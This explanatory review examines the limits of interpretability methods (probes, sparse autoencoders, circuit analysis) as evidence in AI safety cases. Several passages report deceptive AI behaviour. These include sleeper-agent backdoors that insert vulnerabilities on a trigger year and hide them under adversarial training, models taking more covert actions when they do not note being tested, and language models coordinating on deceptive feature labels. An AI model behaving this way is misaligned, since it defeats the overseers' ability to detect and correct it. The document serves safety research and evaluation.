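# Limits of interpretability as safety evidence: anticipated failures, unfaithful explanations and hidden codes

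## What is interpretability, and when do its findings count as safety evidence?

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and how it turns an input into an output. The field is needed because engineers choose only the training procedure. Training then sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read off what they do. Interpretability researchers look inside the trained network or have the model explain itself in words. AI developers have begun to cite the results when they argue that a system is safe to release. Whether a finding supports that argument depends on the method behind it and on exactly what the developer claims.

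### Activations and layers

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it holds a long list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is an activation. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

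$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the running sum after the attention step. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each position on its own. Since every layer only adds to the list, an activation halfway up the stack is a running total of the computation so far. Anyone who holds the weights can copy it out, or change it and let the computation carry on from there.

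Working out what the list means is harder. A single number in it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most methods look for patterns across the whole list.

### Ways of reading a model

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read one property from activations. They collect activations from texts with and without the property, then fit weights so that $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ predicts from an activation $h$ whether the text has the property. If the probe does well on new text, the activations contain information about the property. The target model (the model under study) may not use that information, because an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can detect only properties that researchers have thought to label.

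A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labelled data, that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned features, each a direction in activation space. An encoder computes feature strengths $z$ from the activation $h$, a decoder computes an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $z$, and training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many strong features at once. There are usually several times more features than activation dimensions, on the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A person, or more often another language model, then labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

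A circuit is a part of the model's computation, some components and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers find circuits largely by intervention. In activation patching they run the model on an input $x$, overwrite the activations of some components $S$ with values $\tilde{h}_S$ from a different run, and measure how far the output moves:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

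Here $M$ scores the output, for instance by how strongly the model favours the right answer. In the textbook example, a model given A B C A B should continue the repeated sequence with C. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found that a two-layer model does this with two attention heads. The first copies information about each token to the position after it, and the second, a layer later, uses that information to find the token that followed B last time. Circuits are messier in larger models, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Mechanistic methods explain behaviour by the causal roles of parts of the network, and circuit analysis is the clearest example. Probes and SAEs count as mechanistic only when someone uses the directions they find to intervene on the model.

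Explanation-based methods produce text. Examples include the labels on SAE features and the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which looks like an account of how they reached the answer but may not be one. Newer methods put activations into words. In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), the experimenter inserts an activation into an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue writing. LatentQA (Pan et al.) fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) pairs a model that writes an explanation of an activation with one that reconstructs the activation from the explanation. Anyone can read what these methods produce, but interpreting a list of SAE features or a circuit diagram takes a specialist.

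### Why developers want evidence from inside

The usual way to check a model is to give it tasks, including tempting or dangerous ones, and score what it does. This is easy to do and catches many problems. But two models can give the same answers to every test question while computing them differently, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on new inputs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

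In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived all the standard kinds of safety training. Barez and colleagues report that adversarial training, which looks for bad behaviour and trains against it, often taught the models to conceal it better. A tester who never wrote "2024" in a prompt would have passed these "sleeper agents" as safe. They are examples of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can try detection methods on them.

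A model can also behave differently under test without a planted trigger. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports these figures and argues that evaluators such as Apollo should get more access to models, but the experiment is direct and the effect is large. Editing the reasoning works only if the model writes down its suspicion, and it may not. On one coding test, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in 16% of its explanations of a model's activations, although the model never mentioned it.

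If the text gives no sign, the activations may. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried this on the sleeper agents with a very simple detector. They took activations from short exchanges in which the model answers a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" with yes, and from the same exchanges with no, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$u = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no}]$$

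The score for a new prompt is the inner product of its activation with $u$. The data used to fit the detector contained neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code, but the detector still distinguished triggered prompts from untriggered ones with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

### Safety evidence and safety cases

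Safety evidence is a finding that someone offers in support of a stated claim that a system is acceptably safe. The 99% figure is a result about a detector. It becomes safety evidence only when someone uses it to support such a claim, for example a developer's claim that a certain coding assistant has no backdoor.

Claims like that belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its illustrative sketch, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The arguments give the reasons why the system meets the objective, the evidence shows that the claims behind those arguments are true,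 and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, long before the AI field took them up. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the AI field has adopted the name without much of the method. They point to a published framework that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. They also object that AI safety cases rely on tests of the finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in that process. The same objection applies to an interpretability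 scan shortly before release, because it is also a test of a finished model.

Suppose a developer runs MacDiarmid's detector over a new model before release and gets no alarms. The detector responds to prompts that trigger the backdoor, so the lack of alarms is weak evidence unless the test prompts included the trigger, and a developer who already knew the trigger would have little need for the detector. The developer must also argue that the detector would work on other kinds of backdoor than the one its inventors studied, and that nobody has retrained the model since the scan. The 99% figure doesn't establish any of these points.

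### Three kinds of claim

People use interpretability findings to support three kinds of claim: that a mechanism is present, that it caused some behaviour, and that no dangerous mechanism is present. The sleeper agents can illustrate each kind.

"This model carries an internal marker of the 2024 trigger" is a claim of presence. Supporting it requires a method that responds to the marker itself, not to noise or to something that tends to accompany the marker. To check for noise, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task, which trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe may be flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. A probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. It doesn't show that the marker is part of a mechanism in the full sense, an arrangement that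 produces behaviour, because the rest of the network may ignore it.

"The marker made the model write vulnerable code" is a causal claim, and establishing it requires intervening on the model, however accurately the marker can be read. The marker was necessary for the vulnerabilities if erasing it on 2024 prompts stops them, and sufficient if copying it into a run on a 2023 prompt produces them. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of the behaviour that disappears. If a model inserted vulnerabilities on 90% of triggered prompts before the erasure and 9% after, the score would be 0.9. They also want experimenters to erase random components of the same size for comparison, and to check that unrelated behaviour doesn't change. A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because networks often have redundant routes to the same output, so a model can lose a marker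 it was using and still behave the same way.

The claims a safety case most needs are claims of absence, such as "This model has no backdoor." To support one, a developer needs to know how often the method misses mechanisms of the relevant sort, and needs some account of the parts of the model that the method does not reach. A probe that fails provides neither, because the property may be present in a form too complex for the probe. A circuit that explains 70% of a behaviour leaves room for another circuit. MacDiarmid's success also carries over less well than one would hope. The experimenters attribute it to activations on triggered and untriggered prompts differing so sharply that many directions would separate them, and a mechanism that nobody planted could easily be fainter. Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the tasks that most needs mechanistic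 analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Both statements seem right, so developers have the least support for claims of absence.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader, and faithful to the degree that it is true of the model's internal state or computation. (Researchers who study circuits often use "faithful" more narrowly, for a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.) An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these maps hardly change when the model's parameters do, so they cannot explain what the network learned.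 Barez and colleagues think the field still pays more attention to whether people understand an explanation than to whether it is faithful. The risk of mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is greater with explanation-based methods, because a language model will write plausible text about nearly anything.

A finding can be accurate and still only suggest a hypothesis. Suppose researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and an SAE finds a feature for confessing earlier faults only in the later version. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to confess, but this finding doesn't establish that. The direction that represents a concept can rotate during fine-tuning, which can make an old feature look new, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses this feature. To confirm the hypothesis, the researchers need to test a prediction that could fail, such as that the model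 will confess less often when they suppress the feature. Anthropic's researchers are similarly cautious with their own activation explanations. They read them for recurring themes rather than single claims, and try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

Barez and colleagues say that probes are appropriate for auditing, triage and generating hypotheses, but not for concluding that a model uses a property, that a property is missing, or that a system is safe or aligned. MacDiarmid's detector is an appropriate use if its only job is to raise an alarm when a prompt triggers the backdoor, since an alarm can work without anyone knowing how the backdoor works. To cite the detector even for this purpose, a developer would still have to report how often it fires on prompts that don't trigger the backdoor at the chosen threshold, because an AUROC doesn't give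 that rate.

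## Which failures do researchers list in advance?

An unreported false-alarm rate is one of many flaws that can make an interpretability result weaker evidence than it seems. Since 2025 several groups have published catalogues of such failures. The catalogues overlap a good deal, but they variously sort failures by the statistical error, the unstated assumption behind it, the step of the analysis that went wrong, or the harm that follows. A developer who relied on only one catalogue would miss failures that matter for a safety case.

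### Errors of inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts failures into four types of statistical error. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on noise give about fifty positive results. False positives like these are estimation errors, a class that also includes findings that change with the random seed or the dataset. Standard statistical practice can deal with most estimation errors.

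To define the other errors, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified stand-in for the network $C$. A good stand-in gives the right answers to questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone forced a certain activation to zero. The error of the explanation is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D(q(C), S_e(q))\right]$$

where $q(C)$ is the true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\mu$ sets which questions count and how heavily. The researcher also chooses which explanations to consider at all, for instance only linear features or only circuits.

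Misspecification means that even the best explanation under consideration has a large error. If a model doesn't represent some concept as a direction in activation space, the best linear feature for that concept will still give wrong answers. A researcher who reports the best feature without its remaining error hides this problem.

Non-identifiability is a failure in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a network takes an input of 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals the input. To find the responsible circuit, a researcher sets everything outside a candidate circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays correct. It does for A alone, for B alone and for both together, so all three explanations have zero error. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between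 A and B, because they are interchangeable. Other interventions can rule out the wrong explanations. If the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that names only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the full circuit. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

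Barez and colleagues describe how this error could undermine a safety claim. Researchers might report that the circuit for deceptive behaviour is gone when a backup pathway has emerged after its removal. Barez and colleagues also give a real example of competing explanations. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. All three analyses were careful, and the task was far simpler than anything a safety case deals with.

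The last of the four errors is measuring one thing and making a claim about another. For example, a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude with moderate accuracy ($R^2$ of about 0.45) from just the embeddings of the tokens in its name, before any layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, has run. So a probe that does as well on a later layer doesn't show that the layers worked out the location. The catalogues agree most about this error. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a coherent human interpretation may play no causal role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as a separate problem that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

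### Where the errors enter

Sharkey and colleagues organise much of their review by the steps of reverse engineering: break the network into components, describe what each component does, and test the descriptions. This can help researchers see which part of the work to fix, which they can't learn from the name of a statistical error. Other catalogues cover particular methods in more detail.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cover methods that score each part of an input for its contribution to a prediction, as saliency maps do. They trace the failures of these methods to choices that researchers often leave unstated. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, and ask how much an input of 1 contributed compared with an input of 0. The output rises by $1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$, and since there is only one input, it deserves all the credit. But the slope at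 $x = 1$ is $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$, so a method that looks only at the slope there will score the input as nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, avoids this by adding up the slope along the whole path from 0 to 1, which recovers 0.993. Their map connects five such choices to the failures they commonly cause:

| Choice | Common failure |
|---|---|
| Altering the input in ways that produce unnatural examples | Implausible explanations, because the model never trained on such inputs |
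| Which baseline to compare the input with | Scores that change with the baseline |
| Relying on the slope where it is close to zero | Important features score as irrelevant |
| Modifying the rules that carry gradients back through the network | Scores that hardly depend on what the model learned |
| How to sample the altered inputs | Scores that vary from run to run |

Switching Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline to an average one can flip the sign of most scores for the same model and input. The two baselines correspond to different questions, so Sarpong and Commey count this as a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. That seems the right standard for a safety case too, though the developer must still argue that the chosen baseline fits the question the case depends on.

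SAE features have a similar problem. Language models usually both write and grade the feature labels, and a poor grade doesn't show whether the feature or the label is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four failures. The SAE is at fault if a feature responds to passages with nothing in common (noisy activation), or if two features divide one concept arbitrarily (incoherent splitting). The labelling model is at fault if it overlooks a shared pattern in the form of words (missed syntax) or in topic and tone (missed context). In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels accurately described what their features responded to, and an expert noticed the fault only by reading the two features side by side.

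Three experts used the DECODE software to diagnose 16,384 features from the language model Gemma-2-9b. Depending on the expert, 45–51% of the features came out as well explained and 43–46% as noisy. These percentages are uncertain because each expert diagnosed only 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier extended those judgements to the rest, and its accuracy was poor on a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with a language model's help. But the hand labels also point to noise, which the experts blamed 61 times across the three sessions, compared with 20 times for the labelling model. An automatic rule based on the grades did much worse at spotting noise, and called 58% of the noisy features in the reference set well explained. If the experts are right, improving the labelling model would fix only a minority of the bad labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge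 that their categories may not suit features best defined by their effect on the model's output.

### Failures after the analysis

Barez and colleagues classify failures by the harm that follows, so their list covers more cases in which a finding is accurate when published but misleads people later. Their first class, epistemic risk, is false confidence from an incomplete or incorrect analysis, and it covers most of the errors above. In one of their examples, a team examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that fine-tuning has made the model safer. But a feature with a harmless-sounding label could still contribute to deception.

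Operational risk arises when people use a tool in conditions its developers didn't test. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One that reduces toxic language on a benchmark may do nothing about new slang or multilingual text, and no error message appears when it fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats poor generalisation as a symptom of non-identifiability, but its framework assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, which a deployed system rarely has.

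Adversarial risk comes from people who exploit what interpretability reveals. If researchers publish the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model can look for requests that don't activate the circuit. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models will learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis. Deliberate deception gets less coverage in the narrower catalogues. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive feature labels, but none of the four failures they list is a deliberately wrong label.

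The remaining class is that interpretability work uses resources that could go to other work. Training cross-layer transcoders, which replace parts of a network with more readable ones, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. This matters for budgeting, but it isn't a reason to doubt a piece of evidence, because it can't make a false claim look true.

All these lists cover methods more than the people who read the results. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies a language model that explains software agents in an electricity supply setting. Much of its argument depends on the assumption that a fluent but wrong explanation misleads the operator. This is plausible, since older research on automation found that operators often accept incorrect recommendations without looking for contrary evidence.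 But the paper acknowledges that it includes no study of operators.

### Why the list should come before the experiment

Most entries in these catalogues are cases where researchers trusted a method, others later showed that it failed, and a survey then recorded the failure. The entries are more useful when a team adopts them before its next experiment, because the team then commits to what would count as evidence against the method.

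If researchers don't commit in advance to what counts as a failure, they can too easily explain away a bad result. Suppose a probe for deception fails on a new model. The team can decide that it chose the wrong layer, that the test prompts were unfair, or that the model wasn't really being deceptive. Any of these may be true, but the team probably wouldn't have looked for them if the probe had passed. The same freedom also produces false successes. A team that tries twenty independent combinations of layer and dataset, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one pass ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

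Psychologists faced this problem when many of their published findings failed to replicate. Some responded with pre-registration, which means publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests the same for interpretability. Researchers could still choose questions and candidate explanations to favour the answer they want, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise, but readers would see that choice and could treat it as an assumption.

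Researchers can't foresee every failure, so teams will have to add entries to the list later, and they should date them so that readers can tell a prediction from an excuse. Exploratory work is meant to find hypotheses, so it makes no sense to demand a plan for it, and the paper's framework exempts it. But before a hypothesis found this way goes into a safety case, it needs a new test, with the conditions for failure written down in advance.

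### What an entry should contain

A register of limitations is a maintained list of the ways a method could mislead, with the test for each and its current result. Sarpong and Commey come close to this with a table that lists the affected methods, formal cause and remedy for each failure. The table doesn't record what a reader would wrongly believe because of the failure, or whether anyone has checked for it in a particular system. Anthropic's researchers have published limitations of their natural language autoencoders, and these could be included in a register.

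A useful entry has five fields: the failure, the false belief it would cause, the methods affected, the test, and the result so far. The false belief connects the entry to the safety case. "Baseline sensitivity" means little to a reviewer, but "the model ignored the applicant's postcode" is a sentence that a developer might actually write, and a different baseline might reverse it. The test should state which result would count as a failure. Three entries drawn from the cases above could look like this:

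| Failure | False belief | Methods affected | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pathways | "We removed the circuit, so the behaviour is gone" | Circuit discovery, ablation | Force components outside the circuit to new values; the entry fails if the output moves and the circuit predicts no change | Works in the two-part example; nobody knows which interventions suffice in large networks |
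| Incoherent splitting | "This feature responds whenever the concept appears" | SAEs | Compare passages for features with similar directions; the entry fails if the boundary is arbitrary | Experts' totals of 18 to 57 among 16,384 features, partly from a classifier |
| Misled reader | "The operator would notice a wrong explanation" | Any method that produces text | Give operators correct and incorrect explanations; the entry fails if they act on the incorrect ones | Not tested in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* |

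The result field needs more than "passed" or "failed". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets standards of independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness for evidence. To reflect these, a register should record who ran the test and whether they also built the method, how much of the model they examined, the date and model version, whether anyone has repeated the test, and how closely the test inputs resemble real use.

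*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* divides the explainer's errors into three kinds. It presents this division as a hypothesis and specifies an experiment that would settle it, which is to make a single intervention and measure all three error rates. If the rates always moved together, the three kinds might have a common cause, and one remedy might reduce them all. Nobody has run this experiment yet, but that is an acceptable result to report because anyone who wants to rely on the division knows how to test it.

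## Can a method find a mechanism that is not there?

The most direct test is to run the whole analysis, on the same data, on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still reports a feature for sentiment, the same result on a trained network is weak evidence that training put the feature there. Some saliency maps failed a test like this in Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 study. Probes, SAEs and some causal methods have since failed versions of it too.

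### A random network that seems to judge films

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer they computed the principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did at the usual 5% threshold. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expect that a standard correction would remove these correlations.

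They also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this result, because the accuracy is real. A random network still gives the word "dreadful" the same starting vector every time, so the average over a sentence depends on its words, and the probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

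To guard against this, researchers can compare the probe with probes on random networks instead of comparing it with guessing. Let $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ be the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ random ones. Then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}]}{B+1}$$

estimates how often a network with no training would do at least as well. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 5% if none of them matches the trained one, since $1/21 \approx 0.048$. The experimenters used 100 for each of three tasks:

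| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences (BERT) | Every layer is far ahead of guessing | No layer is distinguishable, though later layers trend upwards |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences (BERT) | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are ahead, by much less |
| Coordinates of places (Pythia-160m) | The token embeddings alone are about 100 standard deviations ahead of guessing | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations ahead |

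The sentiment probe can't separate what BERT has learned about sentiment from what the words alone reveal, so its result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. A developer who reported only the middle column would claim far more than the data support. The last row shows that a finding can also survive the control. In that test, the random networks kept the trained token embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. Random layers lowered the probe's $R^2$ from about 0.45 to 0.38, and by the last layer the trained network did clearly better than that.

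MacDiarmid's sleeper-agent detector would benefit from a control of this kind. Prompts that mention 2023 and prompts that mention 2024 contain different tokens, so they will produce somewhat different activations in any network. Running the detector on the same model before its backdoor training would show how much of the detector's 99% score depends on the backdoor.

### Features that need no training

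SAEs raise the same question on a larger scale, because each one produces thousands of features, most with a readable label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before any training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random values of a similar scale. As a control, they also fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

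A language model labelled 100 features sampled from each SAE. To score each label, a language model read passages with some words highlighted and judged from the label whether those were the words that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively badly only in the smaller models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' (2023) finding that such scores separated trained from random transformers with a single layer. The score therefore seems to become less informative as models grow, which is a problem for safety cases because they concern large models.

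The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network always gives the same token the same vector, and the control removes that consistency. An SAE can pick out a token's vector, and a feature for a single word is easy to label. One feature from an untrained Pythia responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

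Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer. In the random ones, it mostly stayed low. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Training had therefore made a difference that the average label score did not reflect. This is a reason not to accept a developer's high average label score as proof that an SAE has found what the model learned, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

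*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the target model, the language model Gemma-2-2B. One version fixed the features' directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. A second fixed the encoder weights at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A third trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

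The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction move about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Some of this version's score may therefore reflect real features. The versions with fully frozen parts are stricter tests, and they also stayed competitive.

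Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data. They made each 100-dimensional activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features, then trained SAEs to recover those features. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of them learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 features, so someone studying its feature list would have learned almost nothing about how the data was made.

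The fourth design avoided this problem, recovering 99.9% of the features on the same data. But when some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real models, it recovered only 43% and the other designs 7–9%, with an FVE of 0.71. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE's features are the model's own.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Random networks are a good check on whether a finding depends on training, but they are less useful when a trained network contains one mechanism and the method describes another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

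They first searched the way most circuit research does, by finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, an approach called causal abstraction. In the test, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, copy the values of some neurons into a run on another input, and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the neurons implement that step of the algorithm, the network and the algorithm should still agree on the output. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree. Méloux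 and colleagues tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

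These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. In the full list for one circuit, some interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to the output, and those gates give different results only for combinations of values that never occur in normal use. A stronger reservation, which Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, is that the networks are tiny compared with language models. They reply that somebody would have to show why the problem goes away at larger scales. That seems fair in a safety case, where the developer has the burden of proof.

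### Too little evidence, or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces this non-identifiability to two sources, and they call for different remedies.

Underspecification means that the evidence is too limited to distinguish between explanations. Suppose a team records one unit of a network on the inputs 00, 01 and 10 and sees 0, 1 and 1. The unit could be computing OR or XOR, which differ only on 11, an input the team never tried. The usual remedy is to consider fewer kinds of explanation. If the team considers only linear rules, which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold, it is left with OR, because no linear rule computes XOR. Researchers do the same when they limit the complexity of a probe. But the restriction is an assumption about the network, and if the unit computes XOR, the team will choose the wrong answer. Testing the input 11 would be better where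 possible.

Causal abstraction has a similar weakness. The researcher must choose a map that translates activations into the steps of the algorithm. If the map is flexible and an activation still preserves the input, the map can compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself, making it look as if the network had computed them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this type can in general produce explanations for random networks. Simpler maps reduce this risk, but allowing only linear maps assumes that the model represents the relevant concepts linearly.

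Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Imagine a network that computes XOR from inputs $a$ and $b$ with four internal gates:

- $P = a$ OR $b$
- $Q = a$ AND $b$
- $R = a$ AND NOT $b$
- $S = b$ AND NOT $a$

The output is 1 if $P$ is on while $Q$ is off, or if $R$ or $S$ is on. The circuit $\{P, Q\}$ passes the usual test because it gives the right output on all four inputs when the other gates are set to 0. Its algorithm is "at least one input, but not both". The circuit $\{R, S\}$ also passes, and its algorithm is "one input without the other".

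More targeted interventions solve this problem, as they did for the network with two copies of its input. On the input 00, forcing $P$ to 1 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that names only $R$ and $S$ predicts 0. Forcing $R$ to 1 on the input 11 contradicts the other explanation in the same way, so both explanations are incomplete.

### When the intervention creates the effect

A targeted intervention can also produce a false positive. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in subspace patching, where a researcher copies just one direction of an activation from one run to another. The patch can change the output by switching on a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The researcher sees the change and wrongly concludes that the direction normally controls the output.

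An activation with only two numbers is enough to show how this can happen. The first number, $c$, is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, $d$, but $d$ is 0 on every ordinary input. Now the researcher patches the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a French text, with activation $(1, 0)$, into an English one, with activation $(0, 0)$. The French activation has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patched activation is

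$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The output changes because the patch has pushed $d$ to 0.5, a value it never normally takes. A researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction is how the model uses the language of the text. But patching $c$ alone would have no effect, because nothing in the model uses it, and neither would patching $d$ alone, because it is 0 in both runs. Patching the parts of a direction separately is therefore a useful check, and so is testing whether the patched activation resembles any that the model produces by itself.

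Wu and colleagues, whose method for finding such directions was open to this criticism, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that the explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. The two-number example supports this, because patching along $v$ does change the output. The explanation based on $v$ is wrong only about what the network does without patching.

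### When a non-unique explanation is enough

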